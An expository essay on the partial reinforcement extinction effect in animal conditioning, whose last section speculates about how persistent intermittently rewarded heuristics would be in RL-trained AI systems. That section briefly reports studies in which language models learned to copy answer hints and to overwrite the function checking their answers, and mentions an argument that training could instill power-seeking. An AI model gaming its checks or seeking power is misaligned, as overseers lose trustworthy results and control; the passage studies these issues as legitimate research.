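*Within- and between-subjects partial reinforcement effects with an autoshaped response* (Crawford, Steirn and Pavlik, 1985) reports results that contradict it. The researchers lit a key for seven seconds on each trial. Food followed the light on every trial for six Japanese quail and on half the trials for six others. After 23 training sessions, the quail had seven days of extinction.

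The quail with 50% pairing pecked more during extinction, but they had also pecked more at the end of training. When Crawford and colleagues divided each bird's pecking by its own rate over the last three days of training, pecking declined equally fast in the two groups. If the number of missed deliveries had determined how fast pecking declined, it should have declined half as fast in the quail with 50% pairing as in the others.

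Crawford and colleagues then gave the same birds 15 more training sessions and a second period of extinction. This time, pecking fell faster after continuous pairing even as a proportion of its starting rate. Finally, they swapped the two groups' schedules, trained the birds with new stimuli, and found no significant difference in extinction on any measure. With only six birds in each group and large differences between individuals, chance could explain much of this inconsistency.

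### Which measure is right?

Hilton anticipated this problem and set out when a difference in extinction counts as clear evidence. The table compares animals given intermittent pairing with animals given continuous pairing.

| Response at the end of training, after intermittent pairing | Response in extinction, after intermittent pairing | Evidence that intermittent pairing slows extinction |
|---|---|---|
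| Weaker | Stronger | Clear |
| Equal | Stronger | Clear |
| Stronger | Stronger | Ambiguous |
| Weaker | No stronger, but with a smaller decline | Ambiguous |

The quail with 50% pairing pecked more than the other quail from the start, so their higher rate of pecking in extinction might only mean that uncertain food makes birds peck more, as the pigeon experiments on uncertainty suggest. The dogs with intermittent pairing salivated less than the other dogs at the start and never salivated more. Their smaller decline might only mean that their salivation had less room to fall.

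Dividing by the starting rate only partly corrects for differences in starting level, because a response that starts high may lose a different proportion from one that starts low for reasons unrelated to pairing. Hilton therefore added a group with continuous pairing and trained it only until its response was as strong as that of the animals with intermittent pairing. If the two groups then declined at different rates, the starting level could not be the reason.

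### When one animal learns about both signals

An experimenter can also avoid differences between groups by training each animal with two signals, one always followed by food and the other only sometimes. For rewarded responses, this design often reverses the partial reinforcement extinction effect, so that the continuously rewarded response lasts longer. Crawford and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments that had used this design with Pavlovian learning in animals. Both measured conditioned fear in rats and found small but significant reversals (Pavlik and Domato, 1977).

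Crawford and colleagues trained eight more quail in this way. When a signal appeared alone, the birds pecked it equally often whether food had always followed it or had followed it half the time, both in training and in extinction. To check whether the birds had noticed the difference, the researchers showed four of them both signals at once on a few trials per session. These quail strongly preferred the signal that always came with food.

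During five days of extinction, the birds' preference reversed, both in which signal they pecked first and in how often they pecked each one at all. One would expect this reversal if intermittent pairing made a signal weaker but more durable.

However, the shift was small and did not appear in the birds' total pecks. Crawford and colleagues thought it might have happened only because the birds' stronger preference had already been extinguished. A bird that keeps choosing one signal and finding no food may try the other, regardless of how durable it is.

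Rescorla (1999), in *Within-subject partial reinforcement extinction effect in autoshaping*, found a clearer effect in three experiments with pigeons. Each bird learned about several lights on a key:

- In the first experiment, pecking declined more slowly for a light with 50% pairing than for one with 100%.
- In the second, it declined more slowly for a light with 25% pairing than for one with 100%.
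- In the third, it declined more slowly for a light with 25% pairing than for one with 75%.

The slower extinction in the third result cannot depend on one light always having been followed by food, because both lights had often come without food in training. The results also count against theories based on frustration or on memory of unrewarded trials, since the same bird has the same frustration and memories with both lights.

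According to *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024), J. A. Harris and colleagues repeated the effect within individual rats in papers published from 2017 to 2020. One of these, *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials* (2019), reports that rats kept responding for longer to a stimulus that had been paired with reward intermittently, and that this persistence carried over when the stimulus appeared together with a second one. Harris and colleagues concluded that the persistence depended on learning about the trials without reward, not on the lower chance of reward on each trial, which was the entire basis of Gibbon's account.

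It is not clear why Rescorla's pigeons and Harris's rats showed the effect while the quail mostly did not and Pavlik and Domato's rats showed the reverse. The quail may have treated each session as a single schedule of uncertain food, and so responded to both lights as if they were unreliable. This would explain why they pecked the two lights equally. It would also explain why they pecked the reliable light more than quail that had never been trained with an unreliable one, but not why Pavlik and Domato's rats showed a reversal. Pavlik and Domato used shock rather than food, but so did Hilton, who found the usual effect when he compared separate groups of rats.

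### Is it the expectation that lasts, or the pecking?

A pigeon that keeps pecking a light may still expect food, or it may have become used to pecking without getting any. Seitz and colleagues tested this with four pigeons. Each bird saw coloured rectangles on a screen for 20 seconds at a time, above a white circle it could peck. On rewarded trials, every peck at the circle brought grain, and grain also came at the end whether or not the bird had pecked. One colour came with grain on every trial and another on about a quarter of trials.

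A third colour also came with grain on about a quarter of trials, but the circle was missing on trials without grain. The birds therefore saw this colour without food just as often, but never had the chance to peck the circle without getting grain. If intermittent pairing with food is enough to make an expectation durable, the birds should have kept pecking for this colour too.

Over six days of extinction, pecking declined more slowly for the ordinary 25% colour than for the 100% colour (p = 0.02). The decline for the colour with the missing circle did not differ significantly from the decline for the 100% colour (p = 0.43). Seitz and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on unrewarded pecks, which teach the bird not to peck at that colour. A bird that has already learned some of this in training has less to learn in extinction, so its pecking declines more slowly.

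If that is right, the case for durable conditioned reinforcers is considerably weaker. A rat trained with a buzzer and occasional water has often heard the buzzer without getting water, but before the test it has never pressed the test lever without reward. On this account, its pressing for the buzzer would have no special resistance to extinction.

But four birds are too few to show that two rates of decline are the same. The birds may also have learned that the third colour always meant grain when the circle was present and never did when it was missing. In that case, the colour and circle together were continuously paired with grain. Seitz and colleagues doubted this, partly because some birds pecked at the place where the circle should have been.

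The way Seitz and colleagues measured the decline is also a problem. They expressed later pecking as a proportion of pecking on the first day of extinction, when the birds pecked much more than before at the 100% colour and at the colour with the missing circle. A colour with a large initial burst could therefore show a steeper decline even while the birds still pecked more at it than at the others. They acknowledged that the initial burst produced much of their effect.

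Their theory also predicts that the effect will appear only the first time an animal goes through extinction, because by the second time the animal has learned not to respond to either stimulus. The groups of quail, however, declined equally the first time, relative to where they had started, and differed only the second time. Hilton's result is harder still to reconcile with the theory, because his rats' fear lasted longer after intermittent pairing even when they had no bar to press during the pairings.

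### Does richer reward make behaviour tougher?

Behavioural momentum theory compares behaviour to a moving object, with response rate as its speed and resistance to disruption as its mass. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, argue that this mass depends mainly on how much food the animal has received during a stimulus, and that preference between stimuli in concurrent chains measures the same thing. Continuous pairing should then make a stimulus both stronger and more resistant to disruption.

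In a 1974 study by Nevin, pigeons earned food by pecking, about 60 times an hour during one stimulus and 20 during another. When he disrupted their pecking by giving them free food between the stimuli, it fell by a smaller proportion during the stimulus with more food. Extra rewards can also make behavior more persistent when they are unearned. Nevin and Grace describe a 1991 study by Tota-Faucette in which children earned points for relaxing their muscles in two situations, one of which also provided free points or toys. When all the rewards stopped, the children stayed relaxed for longer in the situation that had provided the free ones.

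The partial reinforcement extinction effect seems to contradict the theory, because there the behaviour with less reward lasts longer. Nevin and Grace answer that extinction disrupts behaviour in two ways. Responding no longer produces food, and the animal's surroundings also change, because food had been a regular part of them. The more frequent the food was, the bigger this change is. Their equation is

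log(Bₓ / Bₒ) = −x(c + dr) / rᵃ

Here Bₒ is the rate of responding before extinction, Bₓ is the rate after time x in extinction, and r is the number of food deliveries per hour during training. The constant c is the disruption from ending the link between responding and food, and d is the disruption from the change in surroundings for each delivery per hour that is lost. The term rᵃ is the behaviour's mass, and a determines how quickly the mass grows as food becomes more frequent.

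Nevin and Grace set c at 1 and estimated a = 0.35 and d = 0.001 from an earlier experiment. For an animal that had received food 500 times an hour, c + dr is 1.5 and rᵃ is 8.80, so the logarithm falls by 0.170 for each unit of time. If the logarithm is to base ten, the animal still responds at 10^(−0.51), or 31%, of its original rate after three units. The table compares this with a leaner and a richer schedule.

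| Foods per hour in training | Disruption, c + dr | Mass, rᵃ | Responding left after one unit of time | After three units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.06 | 4.19 | 56% | 17% |
| 500 | 1.50 | 8.80 | 68% | 31% |
| 4,000 | 5.00 | 18.23 | 53% | 15% |

The richest schedule builds the greatest mass but also causes the greatest disruption when it ends, and responding persists for less time than after the middle schedule. Responding lasts longest when r equals ac / [(1 − a)d], which is about 540 food deliveries an hour. More food makes behaviour more persistent up to that rate and less persistent beyond it, so the equation can fit both the usual effect and its reversal.

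The evidence for this curve is thin, as Nevin and Grace acknowledge. The equation accounted for 91% of the variance in the data, but they had fitted four parameters to only nine slopes. The data also included only two rates of food, too few to show that persistence first rises and then falls. Nevin and Grace add that d must shrink over time, since the surroundings stop being new. The equation also allows responding only to decrease, but responding often increases at the start of extinction, as it did in the pigeons of Seitz and colleagues.

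Applied to a signal instead of a response, the equation predicts that a signal with 50% pairing would outlast one with continuous pairing only if the signals lasted less than about five seconds. Crawford's quail saw a seven-second signal, so continuous pairing gave them about 514 foods per hour of signal and 50% pairing about 257. With the published values, the quail should have kept 31% of their pecking after three units of time if pairing had been continuous and 29% if it had been 50%, a tiny difference in favour of continuous pairing. Nevin and Grace fitted their values to behaviour that earned food, so the exact limit means little, but an experimenter could easily test whether the length of a signal changes the direction of the effect.

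The equation also doesn't specify what happens when one animal learns about two stimuli. In a commentary printed with the article, Carlos Aparicio argued that the overall context of reinforcement can account for resistance to extinction. If the disruption comes from the loss of food in the session as a whole, it is the same for both stimuli, and the richer one should last longer. Pavlik and Domato's rats fit this prediction, but Rescorla's pigeons do not. If each stimulus has its own disruption, the equation predicts the same result for two stimuli in one animal as for two separate groups, so it cannot explain why the two designs have so often produced different results.

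## Why would a seldom-rewarded stimulus last longer?

The most influential model of learning predicts that it wouldn't. In the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, animals learn from surprise. Suppose that V is how strongly a rat expects water when it hears a buzzer. Each buzz changes V by

ΔV = α(λ − V)

Here λ is 1 if water comes and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the learning rate, a fraction between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the rat received and the reward it expected.

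If water follows a fraction p of the buzzes, gains and losses balance when V is about p. In extinction, λ is always 0, so V shrinks by the fraction α at every buzz and equals p(1 − α)ⁿ after n buzzes. If the learning rate α is 0.1 and a rat stops responding when V falls below 0.05, a rat that got water after every buzz stops after 29 buzzes. For a rat that got water after 20% of the buzzes, V starts at only 0.2 and the rat stops after 14.

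If the rat in the model learns less from a missing reward than from a reward, the gap narrows but can't reverse, because the always-paired buzzer still starts with a higher expectation and both expectations shrink by the same fraction with each unrewarded buzz. With a learning rate of 0.1 for water and 0.01 for no water, the 20% rat's expectation settles at about 0.71, and it stops after 265 buzzes, while the always-paired rat stops after 299.

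In the model, the intermittently paired buzzer is weaker but exactly as durable. Crawford's quail partly fit this. Their pecking fell by equal proportions in the first extinction, but the birds with 50% pairing had started higher, not lower. Rescorla's own pigeons do not fit it, because their pecking declined more slowly for the less reliable lights.

Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, calls the partial reinforcement extinction effect the most challenging result for models of this kind. He also objects that a missing reward is not an event. If food can arrive at any moment, there is no particular moment when it fails to arrive, so the model has to divide the session into imaginary trials. Shorter trials mean more missed rewards, which push the expectation towards zero. This objection matters less for a buzzer that ends with water, because each buzz ends at a definite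 moment, when the rat can find the dish empty.

### Noticing that the water has stopped

O. H. Mowrer and Helen Jones proposed a different explanation in 1945, the discrimination hypothesis. They suggested that an animal keeps responding in extinction until it can tell extinction from training. Telling them apart takes longer if the animal is used to unrewarded trials, as in Zimmerman's argument for intermittent training.

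*Resistance to Extinction* describes a test in which Welker and McAuley directly varied the similarity between training and extinction. They trained four groups of rats to press a bar in the same box and carried them all to it in the same way. In extinction, one group lost only the food. The others were also carried to the box in a new way, exposed to new sights and sounds inside it, or both. Rats extinguished fastest when the inside of the box had changed, slowest when only the food was gone, and at an intermediate rate when the journey was new but the inside of the box was the same.

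Calculating how much evidence each unrewarded buzz provides makes the hypothesis exact. Suppose the rat considers only two possibilities, that the old schedule still holds or that the water has stopped for good. An unrewarded buzz has probability 1 − p under the old schedule and 1 if the water has stopped. By Bayes' rule, each unrewarded buzz multiplies the odds in favour of the old schedule by 1 − p. The table is for a rat that begins with even odds and gives up when they reach 20 to 1 against the old schedule. It compares the result with that of the Rescorla-Wagner model at a learning rate of 0.1.

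| Fraction of buzzes followed by water in training | Unrewarded buzzes before the rat stops, Rescorla-Wagner model | Unrewarded buzzes before the odds reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |

The match at 0.2 is an accident of the numbers chosen, but the trends are opposite because the Rescorla-Wagner rat acts on how likely water is, while the other rat acts on whether anything has changed.

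A rat that thinks such changes are rare might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the old schedule, instead of even odds. It would then need 15 unrewarded buzzes at p = 0.5 and 94 at p = 0.1, but still only one at p = 1, because water had never failed before. Real animals take more than one trial after continuous reward. Even the people in Humphreys's guessing game took three trials to give up on a light that had always come, and Lazarowski's dogs worked through ten trials without the ball. Perhaps animals allow for an occasional failure in a reliable source of food, or perhaps part of their responding is a habit that doesn't depend on what they expect.

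### Counting missed rewards

In the odds calculation, the number of buzzes, n, is ln 20 / −ln(1 − p). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is close to p, so n × p is close to ln 20, or about 3. The rat then gives up after missing about three expected drinks, however sparse the schedule was. Gibbon and colleagues inferred a similar rule from their pigeons, which stopped pecking after a certain number of missed deliveries. *Affective–associative two-process theory* credits Gallistel and Gibbon (2000), among others, with the general explanation in terms of missed rewards.

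But the two rules differ when reward is frequent. As p falls from 1 to 0.1, the rule that counts missed rewards predicts that extinction will take ten times as long, while the odds calculation predicts 29 times as long. Gallistel reports that the factor in Gibbon's data is ten.

In Gallistel's own model, the animal has a harder problem because it does not know in advance that the new rate of reward is zero. After each trial, it compares the proportion of rewarded trials up to every earlier point with the proportion up to now. It finds the point where the mismatch is greatest and, if the mismatch exceeds a criterion, decides that the rate of reward changed there. It then bases its expectations only on the trials after that point. Gallistel set the criterion at what he describes as odds of 100 to 1 against there having been no change, and simulated training with four probabilities of reward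 between 0.1 and 0.75. The number of missed rewards before extinction closely followed the curve from Gibbon's pigeons, but he assumed the criterion and already knew those data.

An animal could also count missed rewards by the second instead of by the trial. Suppose one mouse always gets food after a 24-second signal, and another gets it after half of its 12-second signals. Both get food once for every 24 seconds of signal, so they should extinguish equally fast if they count seconds, but the mouse fed after half of its signals should take longer if they count trials.

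*Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (2025) reports two mouse experiments that controlled for the rate of reward in this way, and neither found a partial reinforcement extinction effect. It also discusses a study that used these two signals in mice and reached the opposite conclusion. But the mice with continuous pairing in that study responded more from the start and never fell below the others in extinction, which makes the result ambiguous by Hilton's criteria.

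The evidence from rats is also unsettled. Gallistel cites two studies to support his view that the probability of reward per trial is what matters when reward comes at the end of a signal. *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning* (2019) also casts doubt on the idea that animals track reward per second of signal. Animals responded more to signals with a shorter delay to reward, but when the delays were equal, a higher rate of reward made no significant difference. If animals do not track this rate, they can hardly use it to notice that reward has stopped. But the 2019 experiments measured responding during training, not in extinction.

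### One situation or two?

Other models assume that the animal infers which situation it is in from what happens, and learns a separate expectation for each possible situation. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) attributes the partial reinforcement extinction effect to the difficulty of telling training from extinction when reward is sparse. It cites a simulation by Redish and colleagues in which a learning program used the time since the last reward to distinguish situations, and extinguished more slowly after partial reward. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* (2019) likewise explains the effect as a shift in beliefs about which situation the animal is in.

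These models differ from the Rescorla-Wagner model in what happens to the old expectation. A rat that always got water after the buzzer soon decides that it is in a new situation. It stops expecting water there, but it keeps what it learned about the old situation, and that learning can return. A rat that seldom got water treats extinction as part of the old situation, so each buzzer without water lowers its original expectation.

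*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* implies that if partial reward leads an animal to treat training and extinction as one situation, less of the response should return after a rest or a few free rewards. An intermittently paired buzzer might therefore keep a rat pressing for longer on the first day, while an always-paired buzzer might recover more of its effect overnight. An experiment that ended after one session would miss the difference in recovery.

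Wagner's salivating dogs showed a similar pattern, since those with continuous pairing recovered more overnight. But they had also salivated more during training, so their larger recovery may only reflect a stronger response.

### Learning to run while frustrated

Abram Amsel's frustration theory, which he set out from 1958, explains persistence by emotion instead of inference. Amsel defined frustration as a temporary state that results when an animal expects a reward and does not get it, according to *Avian Emotions*. For a rat in a runway, the theory has five steps:

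1. The rat finds food in the goal box often enough to expect it.
2. When the box is empty, the rat becomes frustrated, which is unpleasant and makes it more active.
3. After several such runs, the sight of the alley begins to arouse a milder frustration before the rat reaches the box.
4. On a partial schedule, the rat sometimes keeps running in this state and finds food. Frustration becomes a cue to run.
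5. In extinction, every run is frustrating. The rat with partial reward has learned to run while frustrated, but the rat with continuous reward has not, so it turns to other behaviour.

There is reasonable evidence that the emotion exists. *Resistance to Extinction* describes an experiment by Daly in which rats learned a new response when the only reward was escape from a place where food used to be. In another experiment, rats ran to one goal box and then to a second, and they ran faster to the second when the first had been empty. This result is less convincing than Daly's because a rat that has just eaten may be in less of a hurry.

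The theory also predicts that a larger meal should speed extinction after continuous reward, because losing it is more frustrating. After partial reward, a larger meal should slow extinction, because the rat has experienced stronger frustration in training and received more food for running despite it. Experiments have found both effects. The odds calculation cannot explain either, since it depends only on whether food comes, not how much.

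Partial reward can also make rats more resistant to punishment. *Transfer of persistence from fixed-ratio barpress training to runway extinction* (McCuller, Wong and Amsel, 1976) cites a 1964 experiment by Brown and Wagner that showed this, and also showed that occasional punishment in training made rats persist longer when food stopped. A rat that had learned to keep going despite an unpleasant feeling might well put up with shocks, but one that had learned only the odds of finding food would have no special reason to.

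### Remembering the empty box

John Capaldi's sequential theory explains this persistence without appealing to frustration. A rat starting down the alley remembers whether its last runs ended in food. If they didn't and it finds food this time, the memory of unrewarded runs becomes a signal for food. In extinction, the rat always has this memory, which keeps it running. A rat that was rewarded on every run has never found food while remembering an empty box, so the memory has not become a signal for food.

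On this account, persistence depends on how many unrewarded runs occur in a row before a reward, and on how often such a streak ends in food. The percentage of rewarded runs is not enough to predict persistence, as these invented schedules of eight runs show.

| Order of runs (F = food, E = empty) | Runs with food | Streaks of empty runs that end in food | Length of each streak |
|---|---|---|---|
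| E F E F E F E F | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| E E E E F F F F | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| F F F F E E E E | 50% | 0 | – |

The third schedule should produce no extra persistence, because food never follows an empty run. The other two should produce some. Longer streaks should increase persistence in a long extinction, since they come closer to what the rat will remember there, but a larger number of streaks should help too. Varied streaks should also help, which would explain why unpredictable schedules usually produce more persistence than regular ones.

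Capaldi and Waters (1970) tested this against frustration theory with very short training. One group of rats had five runs with food, another had ten, and a third had five empty runs followed by five with food. The third group persisted longest in extinction. Those rats had never found food in the alley before their empty runs, so they had not yet learned to expect it, and frustration cannot explain their persistence. Godbout, Ziff and Capaldi also found the effect after only two to five rewards, fewer than the eight or so that Hug had estimated rats need before a missing reward visibly frustrates them.

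These results do not rule out the view that the rats were estimating how often food came. In Gallistel's formula, the mismatch between five empty runs and the average over all ten runs is 2.3, which is below his criterion of 3.3, so a rat following the formula would not yet have noticed a change when training ended. It would put the chance of food at 50% and extinguish slowly, as Capaldi's theory also predicts.

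Feeding rats between runs, outside the alley, provides a better test between memory and estimation. Capaldi, Hart and Stanley (1963) gave rats such meals within a streak of empty runs. A rat that has just eaten no longer starts its next run with the memory of an empty box. Normally, a rat that finds food after three empty runs remembers three failures, but a meal after the second empty run leaves it remembering only one. The rats did become less persistent when meals interrupted their streaks. The meals changed neither the percentage of runs that ended in food nor the number of times the rats found the goal box empty, so neither estimation nor frustration readily explains the result, unless meals outside the alley count too.

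Capaldi's theory has trouble explaining persistence when trials are spaced far apart. Hill and Spear (1962) gave rats only one extinction trial a day. If the memory of an empty box fades overnight, each rat should start every run remembering at most one unrewarded run, and long streaks of unrewarded runs in training should not help it persist. Yet rats rewarded less often in training still kept running for longer in extinction. The theory can explain this if the alley reminds the rat of the previous day's run, but then it is no longer a theory of short-term memory. The result poses no such difficulty if the rat keeps a long-term record of how often food came.

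### Does it matter which schedule came last?

Dyal and Sytsma (1976) gave each of two groups of rats one session of continuous reward and one of partial reward, in opposite orders. The rats that had partial reward last, just before extinction, were more persistent. The discrimination hypothesis predicts this, because their last session was more like extinction. Gallistel's model also predicts it if the animal noticed the change of schedule and disregarded what came before it.

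Hulse extended this work to three phases. Some rats moved from random reward to a regular pattern and then to continuous reward, while others had continuous reward throughout. The first group extinguished faster, although it had had far more unrewarded trials. Amsel and Capaldi would both predict the reverse, and Gallistel's model would at best predict no difference between the groups.

*Resistance to Extinction* suggests that the rats had learned that reward was becoming steadily more predictable, so they had reason to take a missing reward seriously. Rats that went through the phases in the opposite order persisted about as long as rats that had random reward throughout. This seems to count against another possible explanation in the odds calculation, that the first rats were readier to believe in a third change because they had already seen two, since the opposite-order rats had also seen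 two.

The order of training seems to affect signals that come before a shock differently from how it affects running. Hilton's rats lost the benefit of intermittent pairing when reliable pairings came first, the order that made Dyal and Sytsma's rats more persistent. Fitzgerald's animals kept most of the benefit when reliable pairings came last. These experiments differed in many other ways, but they give some reason not to assume that a theory of persistent running will also explain a persistent signal.

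### A lasting habit or a lasting reinforcer?

The goal-box experiments did not settle whether the box stayed rewarding or running to it had become a persistent habit. Frustration theory and sequential theory are mainly about such habits. The other accounts are about expectations, so they apply directly to a conditioned reinforcer if a buzzer's value depends on how much water the rat expects after it.

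The theories also make different predictions about nondifferential and differential training. The table shows these predictions for a rat that gets water for 20% of its nudges at a panel. In nondifferential training, the rat hears the buzzer after every nudge; in differential training, it hears the buzzer only before water.

| Account | Buzzer after nondifferential training | Buzzer after differential training |
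|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner model | Weak from the start, loses 10% of its value per buzz | Five times as strong, loses 10% of its value per buzz |
| Odds calculation, applied to the buzzer | Believed for 14 empty buzzes | Doubted after one |
| Frustration theory | Signals both water and disappointment | Signals only water |
| Sequential theory | Signals water even when the rat remembers failures | The same, if the rat remembers only whether water came |

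According to frustration theory, the nondifferential buzzer should be less attractive than the always-paired one because it often precedes disappointment. Daly's rats, for example, worked to get away from a place where food had gone missing. The nondifferential buzzer might still last longer, because the rat is used to being disappointed by it. The always-paired buzzer first becomes frustrating in extinction, when the rat has no experience of continuing to respond despite frustration.

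The rat with differential training also makes unrewarded nudges before most of its drinks. According to sequential theory, it remembers those failures when the buzzer sounds and water follows. Both kinds of partial training should therefore make the buzzer a longer-lasting reinforcer than training with water after every nudge.

This would explain a result that the first two accounts cannot. In McGuigan and Crockett's experiment, and in Armus and Garlich's, the stimulus did better after differential training than after continuous reward. The Rescorla-Wagner model and the odds calculation predict no difference, since food had always followed the stimulus in both cases. But in Saltzman's experiment, differential training also beat nondifferential training, as the Rescorla-Wagner model and frustration theory predict, at least early in the test. Neither theory fits Knott and Clayton's result very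 well, since their rats preferred the tone more when brain stimulation had followed it only half the time. The odds calculation explains this preference if it emerged as extinction went on, but not if it was there from the first few presses.

Fort tried to explain her kindergarten results with the discrimination hypothesis. In 20% nondifferential training, 80% of the children's presses had produced a light without sweets, as in the test. At the 60% rate only 40% had, so she expected a weaker preference, and the averages fit this prediction. For differential training with a second light, she expected the order to reverse. The 60% children had seen the paired light after more than half of their presses, so a button that always produced it was closer to their training than to the 20% children's.

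The differences between Fort's groups were not significant. By her reasoning, children with 20% differential training should have preferred the light that came without sweets, since they had seen it after 80% of their presses, but on average they pressed 30 times more for the other light. Fort had also changed the hypothesis slightly. Mowrer and Jones held that animals fail to notice that training has ended, whereas her explanation requires children to seek out whatever most resembles training.

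### Persistence that carries over

Animals can carry persistence from one task to another, which may affect results even when a stimulus is tested with a new lever to avoid old habits. *Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) describes an experiment by Wenrich and colleagues in which rats got food either for every trip down a runway or for every fifteenth. All the rats then learned to press a lever and got food for every press. When the food stopped, the rats that had been fed for every fifteenth trip kept pressing for longer.

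Rashotte failed to find this transfer in two experiments. McCuller and colleagues thought that learning to press a lever might be the reason, since a rat makes many visits to an empty food dish while learning, which could make every group persistent. They therefore reversed the tasks. Forty-four rats first learned to run down an alley, with food every time. They then pressed a lever for food, and the number of presses required for each pellet rose in steps to 10, 40, 80 or 120, depending on the group. Finally, they had 12 more rewarded runs and 32 without food, at one run a day. The more presses a pellet had required, the more slowly the rats' running declined, both at the start of the alley and over its full length.

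McCuller and colleagues favoured frustration as the explanation but recognised that it was incomplete. If frustration had brought back whatever the rats did when frustrated at the bar, they should have made pressing movements in the alley. If it had brought back their visits to the food dish, the effect should have been clearest near the goal, where the groups did not differ significantly. Being picked up could also have become a cue to persist, since the same experimenter took each rat out of its cage before both tasks. That would fit the strong effect at the start of the alley. The odds calculation does little to explain this result, because food had followed every earlier run in all four groups.

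Eisenberger proposed that effort becomes a conditioned reinforcer. Hard work feels unpleasant, but if food regularly follows it, the feeling of effort acquires some of the food's value and becomes easier to bear. This should apply to any kind of effort, not only to unrewarded responses. He and his colleagues tested the idea by rewarding rats for pressing a lever with either high or low force. Rats in the high-force group made some presses that were too weak to count, so the experimenters required the same number of extra presses from partners in the low-force group to equalize the presses per pellet. In a later extinction test in a runway, the high-force rats kept running back and forth at a substantially higher rate than the low-force rats.

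People show some of the same carry-over. In an experiment by Nation and colleagues, students who had earned rewards on half of their trials at moving a peg later kept pressing a button longer after rewards stopped, even though every press had earned a reward until then.

A rat that has heard many buzzes without water may therefore press a new lever for longer because it has learned to persist, even if the buzzer has kept no value. This could explain Zimmerman's long runs of pressing. It could also explain Fox and King's results, since Fort does not report whether the rats with 10% pairing also pressed more when the buzzer never sounded.

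A general willingness to keep pressing is less likely to confound a choice test. Knott and Clayton gave their rats two levers, and such willingness would have raised the count on both, so it could not explain why rats with 50% pairing made a larger share of their presses on the lever that sounded the tone.

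## In trained AI systems, would heuristics that pay off only sometimes be the most persistent?

Many AI systems learn partly by reinforcement. The system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A system trained this way on many tasks probably acquires heuristics, which are tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations without planning. For example, a system that writes software might learn to add a check for bad input to every new program. The check usually makes no difference, but occasionally it catches an error, and the program passes a test it would otherwise have failed.

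The partial reinforcement extinction effect suggests an argument about such heuristics:

1. Training on many tasks strengthens heuristics that are useful in many situations.
2. Some of these heuristics, like the input check, pay off only now and then.
3. In animals, behaviour that earns a reward only now and then usually lasts longer once the rewards stop.
4. If the rewards stop, the heuristics that paid off only now and then should therefore outlast the others.

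The conclusion would matter to developers trying to train an unwanted habit out of a system, because habits that had seldom worked would be the hardest to remove. The first two steps are plausible, but the last assumes that AI training algorithms share whatever makes animals persist, and most of the difficulties arise from that assumption.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, so it is best treated as a conjecture. The closest writing is about shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes human values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. They form when a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. If a friend smiles at your joke, for example, you become more inclined to joke with friends. Applied to AI,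 this supports the first step of the argument but not the last, since a heuristic that earns rewards more often would presumably grow stronger.

Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, has made a related argument about power. Many tasks involve gaining resources or influence, so training will repeatedly reward an AI system for gaining them. He sees a decent chance that the system will come to seek power for its own sake. His argument relies on repeated rather than sparse reward. A commenter called gwern replied that he could see no difference between such a drive and the ordinary usefulness of power. An agent might set aside savings or buy spare computing capacity for the same reason that people buy insurance, which helps only occasionally. These are good examples of heuristics that pay off only sometimes, but gwern and Turner were debating whether the agent would want power for its own sake, not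 how long the heuristics would last.

*shard theory is it true for humans* compares shard theory with research on conditioning and mentions B. F. Skinner's work on schedules of reward. Its main criticism is that the theory neglects deliberate thought, which can override a conditioned impulse. This criticism also applies to the conjecture, because an AI system that reasons before it acts might notice that a heuristic has stopped working and drop it, however persistent it would otherwise have been.

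### A response or a reinforcer?

A heuristic is like the rat's lever press, because it is something the system does. The closest equivalent of the buzzer is a learned value estimate, the system's prediction of how much reward will follow from its current situation. In some training methods, a rise in this estimate strengthens the action that caused it, even if no reward has come yet. For example, if a programming system's estimate rises when its code first runs without an error, the estimate acts as a conditioned reinforcer by making the steps that got the code running more likely.

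The conjecture is about heuristics, so the relevant animal evidence concerns rewarded responses. It is stronger than the evidence on buzzers and goal boxes, but most of it comes from comparing separate groups of animals. An AI system learns all its heuristics in a single course of training, which is more like training one rat to make several responses, each rewarded on a different schedule. In experiments of that kind, the response rewarded every time often persists longer than the one rewarded only sometimes.

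*Affective–associative two-process theory* proposes that when two schedules teach the same response, its persistence reflects an average of the two, so the sparse schedule loses its advantage. This explanation is based on a simulated neural network that reproduced both the usual effect and the reversal. Heuristics that involve quite different actions might not blend like this. Even so, the third step of the argument is less secure for behaviours within one system than for separate systems.

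### When do the rewards stop?

Developers usually fix a system's weights before releasing it. After that, a heuristic can't fade for lack of reward, however often it was rewarded in training, so its persistence has nothing to do with resistance to extinction. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, that was trained on mathematics problems with a hint giving away the answer and learned to copy the hint. The model failed when the experimenters removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. A model with fixed weights can't learn from such failures that copying a wrong hint earns no reward.

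Fixed weights don't guarantee that a heuristic will appear in a model's behaviour, either. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two language models had to reach a target number by combining other numbers. They could cheat by overwriting the function that checked their answer, and their instructions during training mentioned this loophole. Both models cheated almost every time. When the instructions no longer mentioned it, the cheating almost disappeared. The models had stopped meeting the situation that triggered the cheating, but a researcher who saw only this last result might think they had unlearned it.

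A heuristic in an AI system can undergo extinction, in the sense used for animals, in two ways. Developers may train the system further on tasks where the heuristic no longer earns a reward, which changes the system's weights. Or the weights may stay fixed while the system adapts its behaviour to a record of recent results, such as the text of a long conversation.

### An actor and a critic

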